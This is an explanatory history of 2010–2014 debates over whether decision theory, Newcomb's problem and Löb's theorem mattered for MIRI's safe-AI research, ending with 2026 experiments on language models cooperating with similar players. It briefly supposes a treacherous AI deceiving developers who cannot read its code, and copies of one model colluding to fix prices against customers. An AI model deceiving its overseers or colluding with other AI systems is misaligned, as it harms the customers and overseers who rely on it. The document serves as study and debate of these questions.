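# Early doubts that decision theory and Löb's theorem mattered for safe AI, 2010–2014

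## What was the Singularity Institute working on, and why?

The Singularity Institute was a small American research charity that worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Between 2010 and 2014, its technical research came to centre on two subjects that seem remote from engineering: decision theory, which studies what makes a choice good, and the mathematical logic of reasoners that must trust their own reasoning. The institute's researchers believed that this theory would make a safe AGI easier to build, and that it had to be developed before anyone built an AGI. Charity evaluators, AGI builders, machine-learning researchers and some of the institute's own contributors doubted that it would help.

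Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky was its main theorist throughout. Luke Muehlhauser, who usually defended its strategy, was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them, as Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

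Most of the arguing took place on Less Wrong, a discussion site that the institute ran, and on a mailing list about decision theory. Some of it appeared in published conversations, including *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy put online, and a January 2014 meeting between MIRI and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science.

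The institute called its goal Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are, and stay, compatible with what humans want. In its strategy post for the year, MIRI (2013) described this as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". Most of the mathematics was about how to make the self-improvement stable.

### Newcomb's problem

The decision theory starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor sets a transparent box and an opaque box in front of a person, who may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. The predictor filled the boxes beforehand, and nothing the person does now can change the contents.

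| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) used a predictor with a perfect record over a thousand games. The puzzle doesn't require a perfect record, so suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the person makes.

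Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions only by what they cause. An agent following it reasons that the opaque box is already either full or empty. If the probability that it is full is *p*, taking the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

Now compare what people who choose each way go home with, on average:

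- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

With these payoffs, one-boxers would do better on average even if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time.

Philosophers have never agreed about what follows. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a reference page for Less Wrong readers, quotes Nozick's report that people divide almost evenly on the puzzle, and that many on each side think the other side silly. Defenders of CDT accept that two-boxers end up poorer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that this doesn't make one-boxing rational, because the predictor simply pays people to be irrational.

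Yudkowsky conceded that some problems are unfair in this way. He imagined a predictor that fills a box only for people who choose by alphabetical order. An agent that weighs consequences would lose, but its loss would not be evidence about how to decide well. He argued that Newcomb's predictor, however, responds only to which boxes the person will take, so a one-boxer gets the same million whatever reasoning led to the choice. His criterion for a fair problem was that the payoff depend only on the decision.

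A problem is Newcomb-like when its payoff depends on someone else predicting or copying the chooser's reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma becomes Newcomb-like when the two players are identical. In *Decision Theories*, a primer posted on Less Wrong in 2012, each player scores 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 70 and the other scores 10. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) defects even against an exact copy of itself, because its move cannot cause the copy's move. The copy defects for the same reason, so each scores 30 instead of 50.

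### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Under Yudkowsky's replacement for CDT, timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses the output of the computation it is running rather than a single physical act. The choice applies wherever that computation occurs, including inside a copy of the agent or a predictor's model. Yudkowsky summarized the theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as choosing "as though controlling the logical output" of an abstract computation. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the act come from the same computation, so the TDT agent takes one box and finds it full. A TDT agent also cooperates with its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

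This is different from choosing whatever action correlates with good outcomes. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. In Yudkowsky's figures, 89% of carriers who chew gum die, compared with 99% of carriers who don't. Among people without the gene, the rates are 8% and 11%. Gum-chewers still die far more often overall, because most of them carry the gene. Evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival among philosophers, ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that you had taken them, so it seems to advise against chewing gum. A TDT agent chews, as a CDT agent would, because the gene contains no model of the agent's reasoning.

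Wei Dai, an independent researcher, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. The AI treats the universe as a program, or a range of possible programs, in which its own code runs as a subroutine. For each output it might return, it estimates how those programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected value. It never discards possibilities that its observations seem to have ruled out, so in effect it picks the best policy for every situation it could have been in.

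UDT and TDT agents act differently in the following bet. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses the agent $100, so both CDT and TDT agents refuse. A UDT agent pays because it judges paying as a policy chosen before the toss, with an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

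Dai's specification of UDT was missing its hardest components, and he acknowledged these gaps in the post. The AI needs a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess the results of computations it cannot carry out, and nobody knew how to write one. Nobody knew how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either.

### The argument from self-modification

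Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory so that he could build an AI with it. In October 2009 he wrote that if he had a complete decision process, "I'd be coding it up right now." The line appears in *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a Less Wrong thread about the interview. In the interview itself, Yudkowsky told Baez, a mathematician, that he meant to "plunge into the decision theory of self-modifying decision systems", finish it, implement it and run the AI.

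Self-modification is an AI's rewriting of its own code, or its building of a successor. The case for treating it as the central problem comes partly from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and partly from a later account by two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It runs as follows:

1. A capable AI may rewrite itself. People will probably not write a superintelligent system directly. They are likelier to write a generally intelligent one that goes on to improve its own code or to design something better.
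2. Each rewrite could corrupt its goals. Small risks add up: if every rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.
3. So the AI's rule for making decisions must approve of itself. An agent that would rather have some other rule will install it, and its designers can then no longer rely on what they originally wrote.
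4. Nobody has a theory of how to build such a rule.

Yudkowsky called the property in step 3 reflective consistency. A decision rule has it if an agent using the rule would not choose to replace it. CDT lacks this property. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week should, by its own standard, stop using CDT today. Rewriting itself into an agent that takes one box will *cause* the predictor to fill the box, and the agent will get $1,000,000. Staying as it is will cause the predictor to leave the box empty, and the agent will get $1,000.

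The rewrite only partly repairs the agent's defect. As the primer *Decision Theories* pointed out, an agent that starts from CDT values the rewrite only for its effects, so the new version takes account only of decisions that others make after it. If a predictor had studied the agent the day before the change, the new version would still take both boxes. The resulting rule has a cut-off date that no designer asked for.

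Reflective consistency also has limits as a test. Yudkowsky granted that any agent might sensibly rewrite itself under threat, for instance if a superintelligence promised to kill its child unless it adopted some absurd procedure. He therefore counted a failure of self-approval against a decision rule only when the problem was a fair one. Reflective consistency also doesn't show that an AI's goals are good, since an AI with terrible aims could approve of its own decision rule just as firmly as a friendly one. Achieving it would have helped designers keep good goals in place, but they would still have had to work out how to specify those goals.

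Step 4 also had a source in logic. An AI that had to be very sure a successor was safe might demand something like a formal proof, but Löb's theorem limits what it can prove. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and an AI that acts only on proofs cannot in general approve a successor that reasons in the same system. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. *So You Want to Save the World*, a Less Wrong survey of open problems, included the search for a "reflective decision theory" that could deal with it.

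### From the first discussions to the technical agenda

Yudkowsky had TDT by about 2005, but by MIRI's account he wrote up little of it until 2009 and 2010. Meanwhile, from 2006, the institute put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In the summer of 2009, while Dai and others were debating decision theory on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the Löbian obstacle, among other things. The mailing list grew out of a decision theory workshop the institute held in March 2010. Much of the progress on TDT and UDT over the next few years came from that list, mostly from people outside the staff: Dai, Vladimir Slepnev, Stuart Armstrong and Vladimir Nesov.

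At this stage, little information was available for judging the programme, and early doubters were to some extent criticising research they could not read. Muehlhauser, who joined as an intern in April 2011, soon suggested a public list of open problems. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, written while the institute still had its old name, he acknowledged that it had not yet explained much of its technical agenda, and added that much of it ought to stay secret.

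Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano met from 11 to 18 November 2012 for what the institute later counted as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. They showed that a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences can avoid many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference and come close to defining its own notion of truth. MIRI (2013) hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, but nobody had yet explored it.

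The institute then reorganised around this kind of work. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and on 30 January MIRI (2013) announced the new name, along with "a singular focus on research". In the strategy post that April, the institute committed to less outreach and to the mathematics of Friendly AI, partly because a precisely stated problem can attract mathematicians who do not share the institute's worries.

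Five workshops in 2013 brought in 35 researchers. MIRI (2013) advertised the September workshop as a week on the foundations of decision theory. It had 11 participants, and the advance list included Dai and Slepnev. The workshops in July, November and December dealt with self-reflective agents and reasoners who do not know every consequence of their own beliefs. Papers also began to appear. In April, Alex Altair compared decision algorithms on Newcomb-like problems. In June, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft on tiling agents, which build successors that share their goals and standard of reasoning and can build such successors in turn. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the draft on Less Wrong. Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors wrote on cooperation between agents, and the December workshop produced seven technical reports.

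In a post published on 18 February 2014, Muehlhauser judged that the institute had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined (MIRI, 2014). He also wrote that the top researchers he approached complained most often that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

The full agenda came out on 23 December 2014, with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It listed three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Decision theory and reasoning about smarter successors both fell under the first. One of the six supporting papers covered decision theory. In the 2015 version of that paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares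 and Fallenstein (2015) argued that two standard formulations of decision theory could not describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate.

Yudkowsky had earlier talked of coding up the theory, but Soares and Fallenstein had a more modest aim. They wanted the theory so that people could understand why a practical system, however it was built, deserved their confidence. Their agenda also included a short subsection titled "What If This Work is Irrelevant?"

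## Would an AI ever face a problem like Newcomb's?

An AI has a reason to replace causal decision theory (CDT) only if it expects to face Newcomb-like problems, which CDT handles badly. Less Wrong regulars disagreed about whether a real AI would ever face one. Some doubted that good enough predictors exist. Others thought a CDT agent would cope, either because it understood the world well or because it could rewrite itself when it needed to.

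### Predictors that make mistakes

A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?*, an early Less Wrong post, wrote that if they ever seemed to face Newcomb's problem, they would take it for a hoax. The predictor might be less capable than claimed, or the million dollars might not exist. It might even be wisest to take only the transparent box, since its $1,000 was the only money they could see.

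Another commenter agreed that nobody is likely to have good reason to believe they face the literal puzzle. But people often face versions of it in which the predictions are only probable, because they treat one another according to guesses about each other's character, meaning what the other person would do. The commenter argued that a decision theory that does well in these ordinary cases will also take one box in the extreme case.

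The first reader replied that a theory might do badly on Newcomb's problem and still be the best one, if it did better on similar-looking problems that come up more often. The post itself gave a general reason for this concern. For any two decision theories that disagree about some situation, a predictor could simulate an agent in that situation and later put $1,000,000 in an envelope only if the agent had acted as the second theory recommends. Agents using the first theory would miss out on the money, however sensible the theory was. So no theory wins everywhere, and a "better" theory must be one that does better on the problems an agent is likely to meet. The dispute then depends on how common Newcomb-like problems are.

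Nate Soares of MIRI argued in September 2014 that problems like Newcomb's are very common. After two introductory posts on his blog, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* and *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, he described a job interview in a third, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. The candidate comes in seeming either confident or shy, and then acts either boldly or timidly.

| | Confident manner | Shy manner |
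|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | Gets the job, worth $100,000 | Gets laughed at, worth −$10 |
| Acts timidly | Gets the job, worth $100,000 | Gets nothing |

A candidate who reasons by CDT during the interview treats whether they come across as shy or confident as already settled. Acting timidly is then never worse than acting boldly, and it saves $10 if they come across as shy. But in Soares's example, people come across as shy if they know they will act timidly and as confident if they know they will act boldly. The CDT reasoner therefore gets nothing, while a candidate who resolved beforehand to be bold gets the job.

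Soares thought that most human dealings resemble Newcomb's problem. People read each other's faces and form first impressions within moments, and they can't fully control what they give away. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each, based on his model of what would appeal to them. Players of poker and of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, work hard to control what they reveal. He argued that people usually manage well enough because they care about honour, fairness and reputation, which change the payoffs. He left artificial agents, which would not share these concerns, for a later post.

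Soares first wrote that a problem is Newcomb-like whenever information correlated with a person's choice leaks out. A commenter pointed out that this would also cover cases like the gum-chewing gene, where changing the choice does no good. Soares agreed and edited the post to require that the person would have leaked different information if they had been going to choose differently.

This condition is much harder to meet. Another reader suggested that dread of being laughed at makes candidates both shy in manner and timid in action. Resolving to be bold would then leave their manner as shy as before, and CDT's advice would be correct. Trustworthiness might work the same way. If a person's values shape both how they talk and how they act, others can predict their conduct from their talk, but behaving better on one occasion won't change what they have already revealed.

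One commenter made the point with a numerical example. An eccentric billionaire, Mr. Psi, interviews his guests for hours about their lives, then offers them a transparent box with $1 in it and an opaque box that may hold $1,000. According to his records of 463 games, he predicted correctly in 287 of them, or 62%, and one-boxers took home $216 on average, compared with $113 for two-boxers. According to the same records, he ignores every answer except the one about religion, filling the opaque box for theists and leaving it empty for atheists. One-boxers do better because theists in this story take one box more often. Their higher average is therefore not a good reason to take one box, since any particular guest, theist or atheist, gains a dollar by taking both.

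So a predictor's record alone can't show that a problem is Newcomb-like, because it also matters how the predictor makes its forecasts. Soares established that people constantly act on predictions about each other, but his examples don't show how often those predictions track the choice itself rather than some fixed trait of the chooser. His examples were also about people, so the case that an AI would face such problems needed other support.

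### Programs that others can copy, read and simulate

Software meets Soares's revised condition more easily than people do. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a predictor that has the source code can run it and see what it does, without reading faces or checking track records. If the program were going to choose differently, the test run would have come out differently too.

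One Less Wrong commenter asked a few people who take both boxes how they would write a program to make the choice for them, if the predictor would read the code before filling the boxes. They said they would write it to take one box. CDT also recommends this, and disagrees with TDT only once the program exists and the predictor has read it.

In 2011, during a discussion of a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", a reader asked whether people at the Singularity Institute thought such puzzles were relevant to AGI, "friendly or no", or just found them interesting. In the puzzle, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and so find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. It then has no obvious reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and a predictor that can foresee this will leave the opaque box empty.

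A contributor who knew the decision theory work, but did not speak for the institute, gave two reasons for thinking decision theory and Löb's theorem relevant. The first was that anyone who wants to guarantee that an AI is friendly will probably have to prove theorems about its design. The second was that the universe most likely contains many copies of everything, so a decision theory has to work when copies exist.

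The reader was unconvinced, arguing that an AI's friendliness would depend on its high-level concepts, so theorems about its low-level workings might miss what mattered. The reader added that an AI that knew it was playing against itself could cooperate without any formal theory, and that real conflicts are usually repeated, so even self-interested agents have a reason to cooperate. The puzzles also might not be relevant if neither side had the computing power to simulate the other or prove anything about it.

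The contributor answered that computing power does not remove the difficulty. In the contributor's example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma have each other's source code, but only one has unlimited computing power. The stronger player might first think to simulate the weaker one, but knowing the result in advance may itself prevent cooperation. If neither player could simulate the other, the contributor added, a player that would gain from being simulated could deliberately make itself simpler. The reader doubted that this would work, since an opponent with the original source code would know that the simpler program was a pretense. The contributor then defended studying odd assumptions for its own sake, noting that number theory had seemed hopelessly abstract before it was used in cryptography. The reader did not dispute this, but had asked only whether the puzzles were directly relevant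 to Friendly AI.

A critic in another thread raised more practical problems. Reading an AI's code lets you predict what it will do only if the code can't change in the meantime, and an AI that freezes its code to keep a promise can't learn from experience until the promise ends. When it was advantageous, a CDT agent might also pretend to be one that keeps its commitments. Game theorists already knew of less exotic ways for two parties to commit themselves, such as exchanging hostages, and the critic could not see why the institute preferred the bizarre ones.

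Having a program's code also doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. Suppose developers want to release an AI only if it will later keep some bargain. The AI faces a Newcomb-like problem if their decision depends on what it would do later. But if its code is too complicated for them to understand and they go by a general impression, they will release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one. The AI then gains nothing by keeping the bargain, under any of the decision theories in dispute.

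### Would a good model of the world be enough?

In 2012, a commenter on the primer *Decision Theories* wrote that a CDT agent with a good enough model of the world should clearly take one box. The commenter argued that textbook CDT takes both boxes only because philosophers give it a faulty causal model. The commenter thought nobody really expected an AGI built on CDT to be as naive as the textbook version, and asked to be corrected if this was wrong, since it mattered for the strategy of building Friendly AI.

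One way for CDT to reach the right answer is through uncertainty about where the agent is. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Suppose it also cares only about how much money the original gets. If it gives each possibility a 50% chance, it can reason as follows:

- If it is the original, taking one box loses $1,000.
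- If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box.
- On balance, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

Every step in this reasoning is causal. Theorists have since proved that, under certain conditions, the policies open to a CDT agent that reasons this way include the best one it could have chosen in advance. But the argument works only if the predictor runs a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from the real game. It doesn't apply to a predictor that proves a fact about the agent's code without running it.

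The agent might also learn to take one box from experience. Commenters on Soares's post argued at length about AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Some commenters expected AIXI to take one box. They argued that if it has strong evidence that the predictor is accurate, it must give most weight to hypotheses in which taking one box goes with finding $1,000,000. Their main opponent expected it to take both, arguing that AIXI would have learned that the world runs on ordinary physics. The contents of the boxes would then be fixed before the choice, so taking both would always add $1,000.

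They came closer to agreeing about repeated games. Even a very simple learning program would come to take one box if it played many times, because doing so earns more. The opponent objected that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since repeated play lets an agent commit in advance. The objection is fair as a point about the puzzle, but it helps the doubters' case about AI. A real system has to get its evidence about a predictor from somewhere, and if it gets it from past games, it may also learn from those games to take one box.

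Another commenter nearly agreed with Soares. The commenter imagined that the psychologist Paul Ekman, known for his work on facial expressions, fills the boxes. In one version, he reads everything you have written about decision theory before filling them. In the other, he watches your face while you press a button for one box or two, and predicts your choice from that. The commenter thought the two cases call for different choices, because what you are thinking now can affect his prediction only in the second. On this view, an AI with a good model of physics would notice the difference, so the effort should go into the model and CDT can stay as it is.

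Soares replied that they mostly agreed. Once an agent has the right map, the usual CDT calculation gives the right answer. But the map has to include links that most people would not call causal, such as the link between two copies of a program that must return the same output. He wanted a theory of how to draw that map.

This narrows the disagreement. Nobody needs to replace CDT by hand if AI systems learn such links from data. But if designers have to specify how a deterministic program should model itself returning an output that it won't return, they face the question that TDT and UDT were meant to answer. In 2014 neither side had an AI system it could use to test which was true.

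### Can a CDT agent repair itself?

The institute itself had argued that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor will turn itself into an agent that takes one box. One Less Wrong commenter therefore proposed leaving the matter to the AI, since its designers might not need to settle it. Researchers could use toy examples, the commenter suggested, to check that even a fairly stupid AI made the change correctly. Another advantage of CDT was that it could be written in one line of mathematics, while the commenter knew of no such formula for TDT.

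Yudkowsky replied that bad decision theories don't necessarily repair themselves correctly. For example, suppose two predictors each offer an AI the usual pair of boxes, and each is right 99% of the time. The first scans the AI at 11:00 and fills its boxes before noon, when the AI can rewrite itself. The second scans the AI at 13:00 and then fills its boxes. The AI plays both games later in the afternoon.

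At noon the AI considers what rule to install. It assigns probability *q* to the first predictor's opaque box being full. Under CDT, nothing the AI does at noon can change *q*, because the first predictor has already acted. The rule it installs will affect the second predictor, which has not scanned the AI yet.

| Rule installed at noon | Value as CDT reckons it at noon | What such agents get on average |
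|---|---|---|
| One box in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Both boxes in the first game, one box in the second | *q* × $1,000,000 + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 + $12,000 | $22,000 |

The second rule beats the first by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the AI installs it. The remaining combination, one box in the first game and both in the second, ranks last under CDT. The new version gets $990,000 on average from the later predictor but only $11,000 from the earlier one, which predicted that it would take both boxes. Its total of $1,001,000 is far more than the $22,000 it would have made without the rewrite, but $979,000 less than a consistent one-boxer makes.

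A more intelligent AI would do no better, because the AI in the example applied its original rule correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes. CDT gives it no reason to install a rule that would have served it better with the first predictor.

The example depends on the AI being able to write an exception for the earlier predictor. In another thread, a commenter doubted that an AI choosing between a general one-boxing rule and the same rule with an exception for predictions made before a certain hour would have any motive to include the exception. The reply was that the extra $1,000 is a motive. The commenter eventually traced the disagreement to an ambiguity. Textbook CDT doesn't cover self-modification, and the result depends on whether the old rule can determine the new rule's decisions case by case.

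A larger assumption is that a predictor who matters has scanned the AI before it could rewrite itself. If nobody had scanned it before noon, the AI would lose nothing by making the repair. The commenter who proposed leaving the matter to the AI thought it reasonable to plan for that case, since nobody knew whether or when such a predictor would appear. Yudkowsky had in mind an alien AI that wants to cooperate, or one that wants to blackmail. The commenter found that hard to take seriously and asked for an example likely to arise before humanity succeeded or failed at building a safe AI. Another participant answered only that a meeting with aliens could happen at any time in the remaining life of the universe.

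There are less exotic cases, because the cut-off depends more on causes than on timing. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the moment at which a CDT agent writes its successor as having "magical significance" for that successor. The successor takes into account its effect on others' predictions only where the new code caused those predictions. Suppose a second company has independently built an AI that reasons in much the same way. The first AI's rewrite does not cause the second AI's choices, so the new version may still defect against it, even if the two meet years later.

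Blackmail could prevent the repair altogether, according to an argument that a reader of Soares's post attributed to him. An agent that never gives in to threats gives others less reason to threaten it, so a CDT agent might want to become one. But an adversary that has a copy of the original agent can simulate it just before the rewrite, when it still gives in to threats, and threaten to punish it for going ahead.

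Defenders of two-boxing don't have to count the missing $979,000 against the agent. A philosopher who refereed a later paper by Yudkowsky and Soares sided with the two-boxers in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. An AI's designers may not care which choice is called "rational", but they need to know what the AI will turn itself into and how much it would lose because of its remaining flaw. That loss depends on how many predictors and look-alikes existed before the AI rewrote itself, and the early arguments included no estimate of that number.

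### Tests on language models

With language models, researchers had real AI systems to question. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors first found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In 2026 Anthropic reported the same correlation in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results and then tests what models do when they have to play a game.

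Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, with a score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. At first they made up the scores, so the experiment tested only how models respond to being told that they are alike. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

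| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%; always by some point between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of answers when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level, cooperating slowly more often |

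GPT 5.4 mini behaved like a textbook causal decision theory (CDT) agent. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, even at 100% similarity. Other models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move.

Whether cooperating is better on that reading depends on what a model assumes about a player who doesn't copy its move. In the primer *Decision Theories*, the players get 50 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the other player gets 10. Let *p* be the similarity score. If the other player copies the model's move with probability *p* and otherwise defects, the expected payoff is 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) for cooperating and 30 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 50%. If the other player otherwise makes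 the opposite move, the expected payoff for defecting is 30*p* + 70(1 − *p*), and *p* has to be above 75%. Most of the models that reasoned with probabilities assumed that a player who didn't copy their move would defect, though a few assumed the opposite move.

A separate model checked the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The models appealed to their own payoff nearly everywhere and seldom to the common good, so they were not simply being generous. Arguments that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. The written reasoning fits the models' choices well, though it may not show what actually produced them.

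Other results suggest a weaker understanding of the problem. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In later experiments, the researchers calculated scores from the models' answers to standard tests, and the choice of test hardly affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude even responded to random scores. An agent that does this is easy to exploit, because anyone who persuades it that the two of them are alike can then defect against it.

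Kundu and colleagues also analyzed the effect of similarity in theory. They assume that when one player in a symmetric game considers changing strategy, each similar player will make the same change with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, players choose independently, as in ordinary game theory. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and the only stable outcome is the best one they can reach by all playing alike. For two players with *b* between 0 and 1, a stable outcome can fall short of that best one by at most (1 − *b*) times the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With the payoffs above, that gap is 60 points, so two agents with *b* at 95% would each fall at most 3 points short.

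Deployed copies of the same model have made part of the old thought experiment practical. Agents from the same model family already commonly meet in strategic settings, because many users choose from the same few leading models. The exact copies described in the early arguments are still rare. Two agents would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions, and agents working for different users will usually have different instructions. An agent's expectations about the other player may matter more than a shared model. According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln found that cooperation was linked to whether agents expected the other player to reason to the same conclusion, rather than to whether the two were the same model.

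The 2011 reader's question therefore has a firmer answer for near-copies than for predictors. AI agents do meet others that reason much as they do, and their conclusions about this similarity can change how they act. These experiments used short, artificial games and mostly small, cheap models, so they don't show how much money or safety is at stake when deployed agents meet.

Cooperation between copies is not always welcome, either. A commenter on the 2012 primer pointed out that businessmen forming a cartel are also in a prisoner's dilemma. If two rival shops let copies of the same model set their prices, customers would benefit from both copies defecting.

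## Did work on decision theory bring safe AI any closer?

Even if AI systems will often meet Newcomb-like problems, solving decision theory would be only one part of building a Friendly AI, and critics wanted to know what the other parts were. In 2010 a Less Wrong user called multifoliaterose asked this in *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*. To "taskify" a problem is to break it into steps that somebody knows how to carry out. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for anyone with bread and peanut butter, while becoming immortal is still a problem because nobody knows the steps.

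multifoliaterose could imagine a path to AGI. Researchers might start from AIXI, the theoretical agent that needs infinite computing power, and find clever ways to approximate it on real machines. Friendliness seemed to have no such path. An AGI would first have to recognise humans as special, and it was hard to see how anyone could write code for that without knowing how the AGI worked. Then it would have to be friendly to them. The institute's published research programme did list "Mathematical Formalization of the 'Friendly AI' Concept", but this named the goal without giving any steps towards it. One commenter compared it to a plan for colonising space that includes the item of inventing the technology to terraform planets.

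### The search for a list of steps

Yudkowsky replied that his next theoretical task was a reflective decision theory that could handle an AI modifying the part of itself that does the modifying. multifoliaterose thought this sounded like general AGI research, and added that a research programme is only as strong as its weakest link.

The most detailed answer came from a commenter who was working on decision theory. It had three steps:

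1. Study decision theory to learn what information defines a decision problem, and how an agent that is solving the problem holds that information.
2. Work out how to extract the information from a particular agent, such as a human being. This would define the "human decision problem".
3. Develop an efficient algorithm that can go on solving that problem, and find the best way to collect the information it needs.

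On this plan, decision theory comes first because researchers would use it to work out what to look for in people. It is easy to tell a thermostat's goal (the temperature setting) from its belief (the thermometer reading), but nobody knows how to separate what a person wants from their habits and mistakes by looking at their brain.

multifoliaterose agreed that this would be a visible way forward if people could finish every step before someone built a superintelligent AI. But the second and third steps had no breakdown of their own, and without one, any basic research could claim to lead to Friendly AI. Solid state physics might produce cheap new technologies, which might meet people's needs and calm political unrest. Stable governments might then make their armed forces more careful with AI, which would leave more time to solve the hard problems. Why should decision theory have priority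 over physics? And if the later steps ever did start to look tractable, academics would probably take up the subject without any help from the institute.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the physics story depends on a series of guesses about politics, while a theory of what goals and decisions are is obviously relevant to a machine that must pursue human goals. But multifoliaterose was right that the plan's value depended on its second step, and progress on that step was slow. Four years later, MIRI's technical agenda called the problem of teaching an AI human values "vital" but described the existing work only as "attempts to start making progress", according to the summary quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*.

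Another commenter suggested starting from neuroscience instead. Researchers would use it to find out what people value and how they reason about morality, automate that reasoning to work out an ideal, and give the ideal to an AGI as its goal. The commenter described this approach as "full of highly concrete tasks", and multifoliaterose encouraged them to write the tasks down.

Some readers thought it was too early to expect a list. One wrote that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and six years later atomic bombs had killed hundreds of thousands of people. multifoliaterose doubted that nuclear science had been so primitive, and physicists had in fact discovered fission at the end of 1938. But multifoliaterose then looked up the history and found that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Einstein and Niels Bohr had also thought it remote.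 After that, multifoliaterose put less trust in experts who call a technology unlikely, but still had the same main objection, that the institute's research programme was too broad and needed to be broken into much finer steps before Friendly AI would look tractable.

Another argument was that Friendly AI research was neglected. A commenter guessed that the world spent $1–2 million a year on it, and a thousand to ten thousand times as much on the technologies needed to copy a human mind into a computer. The commenter concluded that an extra dollar would do more for Friendly AI. multifoliaterose answered that this depended on whether anyone had promising ideas to spend it on.

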